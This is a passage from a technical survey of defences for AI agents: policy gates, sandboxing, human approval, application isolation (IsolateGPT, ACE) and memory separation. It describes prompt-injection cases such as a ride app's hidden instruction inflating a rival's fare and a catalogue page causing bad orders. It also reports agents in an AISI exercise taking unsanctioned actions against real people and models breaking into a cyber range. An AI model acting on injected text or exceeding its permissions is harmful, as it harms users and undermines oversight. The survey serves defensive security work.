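Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) avoid that gap in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*. In their system, Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE), the owner of a data source sets a ceiling on the actions an agent can be allowed during a task. A separate policy for each agent can remove permissions but not add them, so it cannot permit a call that the owner's policy doesn't mention.

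OBPE uses Cedar to decide whether to permit an exchange, and it can also change the exchanges it permits. For example, it might limit a search to one project before sending it, then remove salary fields from the results before the model sees them.

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems for tracking work and support requests. They counted a failure when protected data entered the model's input, when an exact protected value appeared in an answer, or when a forbidden action took effect. The table shows their main result beside Progent's.

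| System and test | Model | Attacks or failures, without → with | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, AgentDojo | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% → 0.5% | About the same |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | About the same |
| OBPE, simulated Jira and ServiceNow | Four models | 57.6% → 0.2% | 79.1% → 60.9% |

The rows measure different things. Progent's figures count attackers' successes, while OBPE's include cases where protected data reached the model during ordinary work. With related groups of tasks weighted equally, OBPE's reduction is 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9).

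OBPE's lower completion rate is a drawback, though some of the lost tasks were probably ones that agents had finished by breaking a rule. The share of tasks completed both usefully and safely rose by 21.8 percentage points. Despite the filter, four answers reconstructed an exact protected value that had never entered the model's input, and in another trial the agent inferred hidden information from the number of rows returned. Most of the team work at Redpanda, which runs a production version of OBPE, so an independent test would be useful.

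The two systems also differ in what they tell an agent after a refusal. Progent gives the reason and suggests trying other tools, which helps the agent finish legitimate work. OBPE reports only that the call failed, because a detailed reason could help an attacker map the policy. For a help desk that accepts tickets from strangers, OBPE's message is probably safer, as long as staff can read the reason in the log.

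### A second boundary at the operating system and network

The gate can check a call such as reply_to_ticket because the call has a known purpose and a few named values. A call that runs a script is much harder to check because, even with the script's full text, the gate cannot reliably predict every file the script will open or every machine it will contact. Operating system and network limits apply to what the script actually does.

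| Boundary | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Gate for tool calls | The tool, its arguments and the identities behind the request | What a permitted program does once it starts, or any action that bypasses the gate |
| Operating system | Which files a program opens and which other programs it starts | Whether the task justifies opening a permitted file |
| Network | Which machines a program contacts and how much data it sends | The meaning of encrypted data, or misuse of a permitted machine |

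The lower boundaries cannot replace the gate either. Both replies to ticket 1203 would travel over the same encrypted connection to the same ticket server, so a network rule could not distinguish them.

*Agyn* (2026) shows how the boundaries can work together in an open-source platform for running agents. The platform runs the agent and each tool server in separate containers, which are walled-off parts of a machine with their own files and processes. It gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually the tool server's and never the agent's, so an agent with a command line can't find a database password in its own files. The network also blocks connections to any service that the policy doesn't explicitly permit.

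In July 2026, agents in an AISI exercise with no network limit took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The exercise covered seven models and 122 runs. AISI said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, and that they had not escaped from a sandbox. Willison was surprised to find no network sandboxing at all. Restricting the agents to a list of permitted machines would have blocked all other connections, however the models interpreted their instructions.

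A network boundary is also software, and the newest models are becoming good at finding flaws in it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the research section of a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

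The models had their safeguards turned off and were explicitly ordered to break in, and nobody was watching the network. A misconfigured router also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result still suggests that a company should not rely on the network boundary alone, and that somebody should be able to notice and stop an agent that spends hours probing it. It doesn't mean that a help-desk agent will break out of its container.

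### Fixed rules or a model that judges each request

Bhattarai and Vu argue that only fixed software can guarantee that an agent stays within its authority. A model cannot reliably tell trusted instructions from hostile text, so they conclude that some hostile text will get past any filter that relies on content alone, including a second model used as a guard.

Their proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't show how hard such text is to find. A model that stops nearly all attacks may still be worth having, though a low attack rate in a test is not a guarantee. Their guarantee for fixed rules assumes a correct gate that every action passes through. It also covers only forbidden actions, so an agent with permission to send email can still send a harmful one.

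*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the weakness of access rules with a manufacturer's purchasing agent that may read stock levels and place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. An instruction on a vendor's catalogue page causes the agent to place forty bad orders. Its identity is valid, its role allows the orders and the data is within its clearance, so every access passes the check. A tighter rule, such as a list of approved items or a monthly limit, would catch some of these orders, but no rule can list in advance every order that a sensible buyer would find strange.

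*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a Google system that adds a model's judgement to fixed rules. The rules set a minimum level of protection for each action on each resource. A reasoning engine then assesses each request based on who is making it, what they are working on, what they have done recently and how sensitive the data is. It can allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as a request to touch a security key or get a manager's approval. The system works out much of the information the engine needs beforehand, because a slow model would delay every request.

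In one example, an agent called SalesGenie is allowed to read sales reports but tries to open a confidential planning document. Google's older system allows this because the agent and its user both have valid identities and access to sales reports. The new system finds that the user handles only financial-services accounts in the Northeast and that only the strategy and finance teams normally use the document. It asks the user to confirm the request and get approval from the team that owns the data. When the user fails to do so, the system restricts the user's access.

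The example doesn't make a strong case for using a model as judge. A rule limiting SalesGenie to sales reports would have blocked the document without any reasoning. Even in the new system, the challenge comes from a written policy requiring a matching work assignment for access to highly confidential data. AI helps by classifying documents and working out who is assigned to what, which would be tedious to do by hand. But if an attacker can influence those classifications, the fixed rule will act on false information. Valente and Zalewski describe a vision and give no measurements of attacks stopped or legitimate work blocked.

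The two positions are compatible if the model can only add restrictions. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that context can inform a decision without granting authority. If a judge can refuse or challenge a call but never permit one that the rules forbid, the hard limit stays in place. Valente and Zalewski keep such a fixed minimum, but they also expect the engine eventually to waive some challenges when it rates the risk as low. A company that allows this is relying on the model for that part of its protection.

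### Human approval and approval fatigue

Some actions are too risky to run automatically but too useful to forbid. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend sending every high-impact action to a person, however confident the system is, and letting low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high.

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they stop reading them. If the help-desk agent handles 400 tickets a day and makes five calls for each, approving all 2,000 calls at ten seconds apiece would take a person more than five and a half hours a day, and that person would probably miss one unfamiliar address. The gate should therefore decide most calls by rule and send a person only the few worth their attention.

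Progent's solver helps with this, since only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo were expansions that needed approval. A model can also do some of the sorting. In tests in *The Agent Knew* (2026), a model that ruled on agents' approval requests was safe but blocked legitimate work when told to deny unclear cases. When it could refer those cases to a person instead, it avoided this problem and referred 25% of the requests. Whether 25% is manageable depends on the number of requests.

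The approval screen should also show the actual recipient, amount or file from the fixed request, because hostile text can influence an explanation written by the agent. OBPE's design holds the request outside the agent's reach while it awaits approval. The approver answers through a channel that the agent can't read or forge, and can't use the approval to change the request or exceed the owner's ceiling. If the approver doesn't answer, the request expires and counts as refused. An automated message like the one GPT-6 Astra treated as permission would have no effect, because the gate would accept only the approver's recorded decision. Millstone and colleagues did not include lasting human approval in their evaluation, so their results don't show how well people would use it.

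In tests by Shi and colleagues, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 0% of the time when a person carefully reviewed the first policy and every expansion, against 1.0% with automatic approval. The difference is small because most attacks failed before approval mattered. The reviewer was also taking part in a security experiment, so the result is a poor guide to how carefully a technician would review the two-hundredth request of the day.

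## How applications are run apart from one another

The policy for ticket 1203 stops the agent from opening a salary record during a help-desk run, but it can't remove a salary that is already in the model's input. If payroll and the help desk share one conversation, a salary from a morning payroll check can appear in an afternoon help-desk reply that the policy permits. To prevent this, the company has to keep each application's text out of the other's conversation.

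Most research on this kind of separation concerns applications that an agent calls, rather than applications that call the agent. For example, a ChatGPT user can connect a flight-booking site, and the model can then use that site's tools. Connected applications often come from companies that have no reason to trust one another. The help desk and payroll applications face the same problem whenever their instructions and data reach the same model input.

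### What applications share in one context

A model's context is all the text it receives before it writes its next step. Connecting an application adds an ordinary-language description of what it does and the format of its tools. The user's messages and the results of every tool call go into the same context. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a study of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, points out that an agent reads tool descriptions and outside material as trusted context before it chooses the values for a call. Text from one application can therefore change what the model sends to another.

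Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *ISOLATEGPT* with small applications they wrote themselves. For comparison, they built VanillaGPT, an assistant that loads every application into one context, as commercial assistants did. They presented the work at the NDSS security conference in 2025.

In one demonstration, a user asked for the cheaper of two rides. The description of one ride-hailing application, Quick Ride, included an instruction to add $10 to any fare from its competitor, Metro Hail. VanillaGPT followed the instruction and reported the inflated fare. An access check at either service would not have detected the manipulation, because Quick Ride had no access to Metro Hail's server and Metro Hail returned the correct price.

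Quick Ride was malicious, but applications can also interfere with each other by accident. In another demonstration, a user books a doctor's appointment through an application called Health Companion and mentions recent heart surgery, hypertension and asthma. The user then asks for a flight to Paris. The description of the travel application, Travel Mate, invites the model to share any personal information it has already recorded. VanillaGPT included the user's name, email address and medical history in the airline booking, and changed "asthma" to "severe asthma". It also chose first class, perhaps because the user had asked Health Companion for its most advanced service.

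Instructions from different applications can mix, as can their data. Wu and colleagues installed a fiction-writing application, whose description included an instruction to be imaginative, and a symptom checker, whose description included an instruction to be factual. When the user reported fatigue and persistent pain, VanillaGPT tried to follow both descriptions, and part of its answer was a story about a mysterious entity called Fatigue.

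### The hub and the spokes

IsolateGPT gives every application its own model instance, memory and operating-system process, which together form a spoke. A central hub receives the user's requests and passes messages between the spokes. The instances can run the same model. In the tests, every spoke used GPT-4 but had its own context.

| Part | Is it a language model? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
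| Hub operator | No | Receives requests, starts spokes and relays all messages |
| Hub planner | Yes | Chooses the applications that a request needs |
| Hub memory | Uses one to write summaries | Keeps a record of the user's dealings with every application |
| Spoke operator | No | Passes messages between the spoke's model and the hub |
| Spoke model | Yes | Carries out the request with one application's tools |
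| Spoke memory | Uses one to write summaries | Keeps a record of the user's dealings with that application |

Suppose a user wants to email a report that is stored in a cloud drive. The request goes through these steps:

1. The hub planner chooses the email application for the job and notes that the cloud drive may have to help.
2. The hub operator starts the email spoke and, with the user's permission, gives it the request and any stored data it needs.
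3. The email spoke's model works out that it needs a file, and its operator asks the hub for that function.
4. The hub operator finds an application that can provide the file. It sends back the format for the request and the response, with a temporary identifier instead of the application's name.
5. The email spoke fills in the request, and the hub relays it to the cloud drive's spoke if the user agrees.
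6. The cloud drive's spoke returns the file, and the hub relays it if the user agrees again.
7. The email application asks the user to confirm before it sends the message, because nobody can undo that step.

The email spoke can see a list of functions that applications in general offer, but not which applications the user has installed. This makes it harder for a malicious application to learn what else is installed.

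The operators are ordinary programs because every message between applications passes through them. A hostile sentence in an email might cause the spoke's model to request confidential files, but it can't make the operator skip the permission step. The operators also drop any message that doesn't match the declared format.

The protection that format provides depends on the type of data. A program can check that a value is a date or an integer, and neither can contain an instruction. Wu and colleagues also suggest checking web addresses automatically, but an address can carry stolen text in its path, so a careful rule would limit which sites are acceptable. No format check can rule out an instruction in free text, so the user has to read it.

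A good exchange between the company's help desk and payroll would use the narrowest possible types. If payroll pays an allowance for on-call days, it could send an employee number and a month, and the help desk could return the number of on-call days as a whole number from 0 to 31. The payroll agent would get what it needs without reading any tickets, and the help-desk agent would not see any salaries.

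A user can allow an exchange once, for a session or permanently, which reduces the number of dialogs. The user cannot give permanent permission for irreversible actions such as sending email or buying something. The operating system also limits what each spoke's process can do, and an application may send network requests only to its own domain.

In the ride-hailing case, neither application needs the other's data. Each spoke returns its fare to an empty spoke, which has a model but no application, and that model compares the fares. Quick Ride's instruction about Metro Hail stayed in Quick Ride's spoke, and the user saw the correct fares. In the fiction case, the planner chose the symptom checker, whose model never received the instruction to be imaginative.

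The travel case depended more on the user. IsolateGPT also tried to pass the stored personal details to Travel Mate, but it asked for permission first, and in the demonstration the user refused. Travel Mate then reported that the booking was incomplete, so the user had to type in a name and an email address. Because the dialog covered all the personal data together, a user in a hurry might have approved it to save typing, which would have sent the medical history to the airline.

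### What the attack tests measured

Wu and colleagues tested both systems on 1,598 attacks. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent, one of the collections later used to test AgentCap, and added 544 that tried to steal data from the assistant's own memory. They counted attacks that succeeded against VanillaGPT, but for IsolateGPT they counted attacks that reached a permission dialog, because those attacks needed the user's approval to cross from one spoke to another or reach the hub's data. The table combines their narrower categories, weighted by the number of attacks in each.

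| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded in VanillaGPT | Reached a dialog in IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make another application do something harmful | 510 | 23.2% | 5.6% |
| Steal data held by an application | 544 | 34.4% | 15.2% |
| Steal data from the assistant's memory | 544 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| All attacks | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

Every dialog in these tests included a warning, which the hub adds when a spoke requests something that was not in the hub's plan.

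Because no one was there to answer the dialogs, the 7.6% is an upper limit on attack success rather than a measured rate. It is still well below 20.2%, and none of these attacks would have crossed between applications if users had refused every time. According to the notes for reproducing the demonstrations, the evaluation assumes that users reject any dialog with a warning. Approval fatigue makes that assumption doubtful, and a permanent permission would remove some dialogs altogether.

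A warning is also useful only if it is rare during normal work. Wu and colleagues do not report how often the hub warned about legitimate requests. The planner has to predict which applications will help each other, so a legitimate request that it did not predict would trigger the same warning as an attack.

Isolation does not account for all of the remaining 92.4% either, because GPT-4 ignored most of the hostile instructions even in VanillaGPT. The low rates for the assistant's memory are weak evidence, because the attack prompts were written as if the memory used the same labels for data as the applications did. The tests also used a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Newer models resist these attacks better, but some attacks still succeed, as the AgentCap tests showed.

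IsolateGPT does not aim to prevent attacks that stay inside one application. If a hostile email takes over the email spoke's model, IsolateGPT can stop that model from reaching the cloud drive unnoticed, but the model can still misuse the mailbox within whatever the user has agreed to.

### The cost in time and correctness

Wu and colleagues also ran 103 ordinary queries on both systems.

| Kind of query | Queries | Correct final answers, both systems | Average time, VanillaGPT → IsolateGPT |
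|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | Not scored as right or wrong | 19.5 → 21.4 seconds |
| One application | 20 | 100% | 32.0 → 39.2 seconds |
| Several applications | 20 | 100% | 30.3 → 65.3 seconds |
| Several applications that work together | 21 | 95% | 24.7 → 49.3 seconds |

For the queries without applications, the two systems' answers were about equally close to the expected text. The systems scored identically on the other tasks, which shows that separation need not break simple tasks. But these tasks were very simple. The test with several applications gave the model 26, each of which typed one letter of the alphabet, and asked it to type a word. Planning a trip from a user's calendar, budget and earlier messages would be a much harder test of whether a spoke gets enough context.

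The extra time was below 30% for 75.73% of the queries. A typical user would see longer delays than this figure suggests, because 42 of the 103 queries used no application. The average time roughly doubled when several applications were involved. Most of the delay came from planning in the hub and again in each spoke, and from retrieving stored data. Each spoke also started from scratch, though in daily use it could keep running. Wu and colleagues measured the cost on a tenth of the queries and found it was 1.85 times VanillaGPT's.

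The timing tests approved every permission request automatically, so their results leave out the time a real user would spend reading each request. The protection demonstrations relied on the user refusing requests, which a real user would sometimes approve by mistake.

### ACE: planning before any application is heard

In IsolateGPT, language models in the hub still read text that applications' developers control. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) shows two ways to exploit this. An application's description could influence whether the planner used a competing application, and an application's output could stop a task or change how the system reported another application's result. A malicious ride-hailing application again used its output to get its competitor's fare misreported, even though the two ran in separate spokes.

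The weakness in planning can be exploited only if a malicious description passes the app store's review, which Wu and colleagues had assumed would catch it. The weakness in execution is more serious because they had set out to stop malicious content in one application from affecting the others. Wu and colleagues compared the fares in an empty spoke, while Li and colleagues describe a model in the hub that receives each application's output. In both accounts, one model reads what both applications return, so the applications are no longer separated at that point.

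ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, fixes the plan before any application can contribute text. It has three stages:

1. The abstract planner sees only the user's request. It does not know which applications are installed, so it invents the ones it would need, with types for their inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that uses them. To summarise a file, it might invent a document loader and a text summariser.
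2. The concrete planner matches each invented application with an installed one. It judges every pair separately, so one application's description can't argue against another. If several plans would work, it prefers one whose privileges are a strict subset of another's. It then checks where data would go.
3. The executor runs the program. Each application has its own container, receives only the data it needs for its step, and communicates only through a central program that checks types.

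For the check on data, each item can have a set of categories, such as financial or medical, and each application a set of categories it may receive. If items with category sets *L*₁, …, *L*ₙ go to an application cleared for *C*, the plan must satisfy

*L*₁ ∪ … ∪ *L*ₙ ⊆ *C*

ACE rejects a plan that emails bank details if the email application is cleared only for personal data. It does this before the plan runs, without asking the user to judge a message. But the user has to label every data source and the request itself, and the check will miss anything that has the wrong label or none.

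After planning, no language model in ACE reads an application's output. The program handles it as an integer, a decimal number or text, and passes it to the next step. In the 1,054 InjecAgent cases, ACE never called an attacker's application, whichever model did the planning. Li and colleagues also report that their attacks on IsolateGPT failed against ACE.

That result follows from the design, so it is more convincing than a low rate of successful attacks on a model that learned to resist them. It covers only whether hostile output triggered another application, and an application can still misreport its own fare.

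The drawback is that ACE fails to finish some tasks. Li and colleagues counted a task as complete if ACE found the right application and ran it without error.

| Models | Found the right application | Then ran without error | Completed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o for planning, o3-mini for matching | 82.1% | 91.7% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.5% | 85.3% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 81.3% | 82.1% | 66.7% |
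| GPT-4o | 55.3% | 85.4% | 47.2% |

Even the best combination failed on about a quarter of the tasks. Li and colleagues give no figures for an unprotected system on the same tasks, so the share of failures due to ACE is unknown. ACE clearly caused one failure they describe. A user asked it to find "my future flight", and the planner invented a tool that searches for flights by route and date. The task failed because the installed application looked up existing reservations instead. A planner with access to that application's description could have inferred what the user meant.

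Better models may reduce such mismatches, since the models tested are all old by the standards of October 2026. But some work doesn't fit the design at all. In Progent's example, an agent is told to do the weekly tasks in Alice's email, and it can't plan them until something has read the email. The company's help desk has a related problem because ACE, like Progent, treats the request it plans from as trusted, and that request may be a stranger's ticket. The engineers would have to write a fixed request such as "look up this device and report its warranty date" and treat the ticket as data.

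ACE also handles one request at a time, and its developers left longer conversations for later work. The medical details reached Travel Mate through a second request that drew on the first, so ACE has not yet been applied to that kind of case.

### Browsers and phones

Web browsers went through a similar change. As Wu and colleagues recount, browsers first relied on access rules such as the same-origin policy, which stops a page from one site from reading another site's data. When those rules proved inadequate, browsers added sandboxes and separate processes, most recently through Chrome's Site Isolation. Phones also isolate applications. According to *Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026), Android gives each application its own user identity in the operating system, and iOS confines each one with a sandbox profile.

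| System | What it keeps apart | What can cross | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's Site Isolation | Sites, in separate processes | Messages through the browser's interfaces | Browser code and the receiving site's code |
| Android and iOS | Applications and their files | Requests through the operating system | The operating system, using permissions the user may have granted |
| IsolateGPT | Each application's context, memory and process | Messages in declared formats, including free text | Fixed code for the format, the user for the content |
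| ACE | Each application's container, and all outputs from the planning model | Typed values, along a plan fixed beforehand | Fixed code, using labels the user has set |

Speed was also a concern for browsers. Wu and colleagues note that Gazelle, an early prototype of a browser with separate processes, took about 44% longer to load a site. They consider IsolateGPT's delay comparable or better, which is fair for most of their queries but not for those involving several applications.

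A more fundamental difference is how each system handles a message. When one Android application sends data to another, the operating system checks the sender's identity and permissions, then passes the data on without acting on its contents. A language model has to read a message to check it, and reading it can change what the model does next. Wang and colleagues conclude that even perfectly separated contexts will leak when results return to the main conversation, because only another model can judge free text.

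This is right for free text but too pessimistic in general. No model needs to inspect a fare that arrives as a number, and ACE passes along even text without letting a planning model read it. The main question is how much useful work an assistant can do without reading what its applications return. It can compare fares or copy a date into a calendar with very little reading. But to summarise a week of email, a model has to read all of it, and a designer can only limit what that model can reach.

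People also expect an assistant to share more data between applications than a browser does. Few users want their bank's website to share data with their airline's, but they may connect a calendar to an assistant so that the flight application can use it. Every such exchange needs a permission or a rule, so strict separation takes more work with an assistant than on a phone.

### Assistants and agents in 2026

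ChatGPT, the most widely used assistant, does not separate its connected applications in this way. Wang and colleagues examined its application directory in May 2026, when the directory listed 888 applications, up from 122 the previous December. The browser runs each application's buttons and forms in a separate sandboxed frame, but the results of all the applications' tools enter the same chat context, and the model can call a connected application that the user hasn't named. In tests on six of ChatGPT's models, text from one application changed the model's later calls to another.

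Wang and colleagues say the shared context is deliberate, because it lets a user find a flight and then say "add the departure to my calendar". They propose giving each application a fresh context whenever the assistant calls it. The main model would summarise the relevant part of the conversation for the application and inspect what it returned. This resembles IsolateGPT, except that IsolateGPT asks the user instead of having a model check the results. Wang and colleagues have not built this design, so they have not measured its overhead or how many attacks it would stop.

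Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, looked at four open-source agents that people run on their own machines: OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. None isolated tools from one another in the model's context, but some restricted the programs behind the tools. IronClaw runs certain tools in a sandbox with limited access to files and websites, and NemoClaw runs the whole agent in one. Such a sandbox can stop a weather tool from opening the user's mailbox, but the tool's output can still influence the next email the agent writes.

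They propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output. They compare this to programs in a script, which can pass results along but cannot read each other's memory. They also suggest summarising or cleaning a tool's output before the next tool receives it. A summary written by a language model gives weaker protection than a typed value.

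Some products already isolate tasks, rather than applications, from one another. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents such as Codex that run each task in its own cloud sandbox, with a separate copy of the files and limited network access. This keeps one task from contaminating another, but the tools used within a task still send their results to the same model. If the company started every help-desk ticket and every payroll run as a separate task, this kind of sandbox would provide much of the isolation it needs.

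Developers also start sub-agents with clean contexts for reasons other than security. *SmoothAgent* (2026) presents this as a way to leave out irrelevant history and give the sub-agent a prompt and tools suited to its job. The model must process the new context before it can begin, so SmoothAgent prepares most of it in advance to reduce the wait. Similar techniques might make IsolateGPT's spokes faster. A clean context is not a security boundary by itself, because the main agent writes the sub-agent's instructions, and hostile text that has influenced the main agent can pass into them.

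Other recent systems restrict what the agent does instead of what it reads. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, groups IsolateGPT with ceLLMate, which is for agents that use a web browser. ceLLMate checks the browser's network requests, since a click can change something on a website only if a request reaches the site's server. It could block a forbidden booking, but it would let medical details through in a permitted booking unless a rule covered that field.

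The Model Context Protocol leaves the separation to whoever builds the agent. *Breaking the Protocol* (2026) finds that the specification defines no isolation boundary between servers and favours letting tools work together. The paper considers this reasonable if users explicitly agree to it. It warns that full isolation would prevent an agent from reading a settings file through one server and then querying a database through another. IsolateGPT's relayed messages would allow that exchange, so there is an option between one shared context and no cooperation. *AgentBound* (2025) adds that, under the specification, client software is supposed to avoid leaks between servers, and the host application is responsible for policy and consent. Both papers predate the specification's July 2026 revision.

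The company therefore has to build the boundary itself, but its task is easier than OpenAI's because it has two calling applications and its engineers know what each one does. They can start a separate session for every request, load only the calling application's instructions and tools, and give the session a token for that application's data. Payroll and the help desk can exchange the few facts they need from each other, such as the number of on-call days, through a small program that accepts only the agreed types.

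## How stored conversations, files and memories are kept apart

Starting a new session for every request gives the model a clean context, but an agent service usually keeps some data after a session ends, and a later session may load it. If payroll and the help desk write to the same store, a payroll session can save a note containing a salary, and a help-desk session can load it a week later. Under Lampson's rule, a confined program should keep nothing from one call to the next. But most companies want their agents to remember things, so they have to control which stored records each session can load.

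### What an agent service keeps

Five kinds of data commonly outlast a session:

- Conversation threads contain the messages and often the results of tool calls.
- Uploaded files come from users and developers.
- Search indexes hold pieces of those files in a form that the agent can search by meaning.
- Long-term memory holds facts, preferences and worked solutions saved from earlier sessions.
- Saved credentials include tokens and passwords for outside services.

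Developers can give each application its own store, or keep all the data in one store and filter every query by owner. They can also check who owns each result before it reaches the model. The table shows what each choice involves.

| What the service keeps | Separate stores | Shared store with an owner filter | Check on results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | One database per application | Every query includes the application and user | Compare the thread's owner with the caller before loading it |
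| Files | One storage container per application | Every listing and download includes the owner | Check the owner before extracting any text |
| Search indexes | One index per application | The search ranks only the caller's records | Drop passages that belong to someone else |
| Long-term memory | One store per application or user | Every recall includes the owner recorded when the agent saved the item | Check that everyone in the conversation may see the item |
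| Credentials | One vault per application | Every lookup includes the application and user | Check the token's owner before using it for a call |

Separate stores give the strongest protection if each has its own credential, because a badly written query can't reach another store. But there are more stores to maintain, and applications need a deliberate way to exchange any data they should share. A shared store filtered by owner is easier to maintain when there are thousands of users, but one query that omits the filter can expose everyone's records. Checking the owner labels on the results catches that mistake if the labels are correct.

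The company has only two applications, so it can keep payroll and help desk data in separate stores and use an owner filter within each store to separate individual employees' data. Credentials should stay out of the model's input, since the gate can present them to outside services itself.

*Who Remembers What?* (2026) combines these approaches by giving each pair of user and agent its own view of memory. The software either searches only that view or copies it into the agent's container as files. The agent can search these files in any way, because they contain only that pair's view.

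### Why similarity search ignores ownership

An index that searches by meaning converts every record, and every query, into a list of numbers called a vector. It then ranks the records by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| |*m*|)

This formula does not depend on who owns the record. Suppose Ben files a help-desk ticket saying that his colleague Ana can't open her payslip, and the agent searches its memory for anything useful. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses three, which measure how much a text concerns payslips, Ana and passwords. The vector for Ben's query is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

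| Record | Owner | Vector | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's October payslip shows net pay of €3,150 | Payroll | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| If the payslip site won't open, reset the password | Help desk | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.48 |
| Ana forgot her laptop password in May | Help desk | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

If the agent asks for the best match, it gets Ana's pay and may repeat it to Ben. A better search model wouldn't help, because payroll's note is the closest match. With an owner filter, the search compares only the help desk's two records and returns the advice about resetting the password. The software has to apply the filter before ranking the records, because if it takes the best match from the whole store and then discards it for having the wrong owner, the agent gets nothing.

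In *MemLeak* (2026), Mudgal, Zhao and colleagues traced disclosures between users to pooled retrieval, in which one search covers everybody's entries (as described by Lin, Hao and colleagues in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, 2026). In experiments with synthetic users, they could block this path with any one of three measures, which were partitioning the store, filtering by ownership metadata, and checking ownership in the retrieved context.

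Lin and colleagues turn the requirement into a formula. If *R*(*q*, *π*, *M*) is what a search of memory *M* returns to principal *π* for query *q*, then for every query and every principal

*R*(*q*, *π*, *M*) ⊆ { *m* ∈ *M* : *π* ∈ scope(*m*) }

Here scope(*m*) is the set of principals who may currently read record *m*. The condition covers every possible query, so rewording a query cannot get around it. It applies only to individual records, so a summary built from several needs a separate check on all its sources. Bhattarai and Vu describe, for example, a research group whose agent saves each member's preferred methods in a shared "playbook". When someone asks what the group is working on, the agent may summarise the playbook and reveal a colleague's unpublished research.

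### How owner filters go wrong

Filtering memories by agent does not separate applications that share an agent. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory operations, restricts every recall to records with the caller's agent identifier. The restriction is part of the database query, so the model can't remove it. Payroll and the help desk call the same agent, so they would share an identifier and could recall each other's records. The company's filter also needs the application and the user, and the harness should take both from the session.

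Developers can also forget to apply the filter to one way of reading the data. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service. The service kept different customers' data apart. But when an agent fetched a record by its identifier, the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to, not whether the agent was allowed to see the record. An agent with the identifier could therefore read another agent's private record within the same company. This broke Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the monitor. The vendor, Caura.ai, fixed the flaw during the study. Most of the researchers work there, which makes the failure they published more persuasive than the successes.

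An owner filter is also too simple when several people can read a conversation. *Authorization Before Context* (2026) records who was present when the agent saved each item. If *V* is the set of people who can see the current conversation and Aud(*F*) is the recorded audience of item *F*, the software loads the item only if

*V* ⊆ Aud(*F*)

Suppose a payroll clerk discusses a bonus with the agent in private, then opens a ticket that a technician also reads. The clerk is allowed to see the private conversation, so a filter based on her identity would load it. The audience rule keeps it out because the technician wasn't part of that conversation. If the software can't tell who is reading, it loads only public items.

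The software works out the viewers from the sender, the channel and the participants it has observed. At a help desk, it would also have to include technicians who can open the ticket but haven't written in it. The rule protects secrecy rather than accuracy, so a planted false note can still mislead its original audience.

Strict separation may make an agent less useful. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, compares private memory with a hybrid that adds a shared store. The hybrid improved the completeness of the agents' work from 58.9% to 65.5% and roughly halved the number of messages between them. It also increased the overall rate at which information became visible where it shouldn't have been from 11.0% to 36.5%. With private memory, that rate was 10.1%. The gain in completeness is not worth that much leakage for payroll data, but it might be for a team sharing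 notes on printer faults.

### Projects in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft Foundry is a cloud service for building and running agents. A company creates a Foundry resource, where it manages networking, security and models, and creates projects inside it. According to Microsoft's *Set up your environment*, agents in one project cannot access resources in another, but all agents in the same project share its files, threads and search indexes.

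Foundry therefore does not isolate payroll from the help desk if the company puts both in one project, even if each application has its own agent there. To isolate them, the company needs two projects and, because Foundry creates each agent within a project, a copy of the agent in each.

Foundry offers two main ways to store the data.

| | Basic setup | Standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| Who provides the storage | Microsoft, in a system that many customers share | The company, in its own Azure resources |
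| What keeps data apart | Logical separation, which means software divides the shared storage | Separate containers for each project's files and threads |
| Files | Microsoft's storage | Two containers in Azure Storage, for uploaded files and for the pieces and vectors made from them |
| Threads | Microsoft's storage | Three containers in the Cosmos DB database, for user conversations, system messages and agent settings |
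| Search indexes | Microsoft's storage | Azure AI Search |

Standard setup lets the company control where its data is stored and who can access it. With basic setup, the company relies on Microsoft's software to keep its data separate from other customers' data. Both setups use projects to separate the data of the company's own applications.

In standard setup, each project's permissions extend beyond its own containers. Microsoft tells administrators to give each project's identity access to its own file containers, but the Cosmos DB role covers the whole database and the Azure AI Search role covers the whole search resource. If payroll and the help desk share a Cosmos DB account, the help-desk project's identity could also access payroll's threads. Foundry's software normally selects the right container, but if it selected the wrong one, the permissions would not block access. Giving payroll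 its own Cosmos DB account and search resource would separate the two projects' data much more strongly, at some extra cost.

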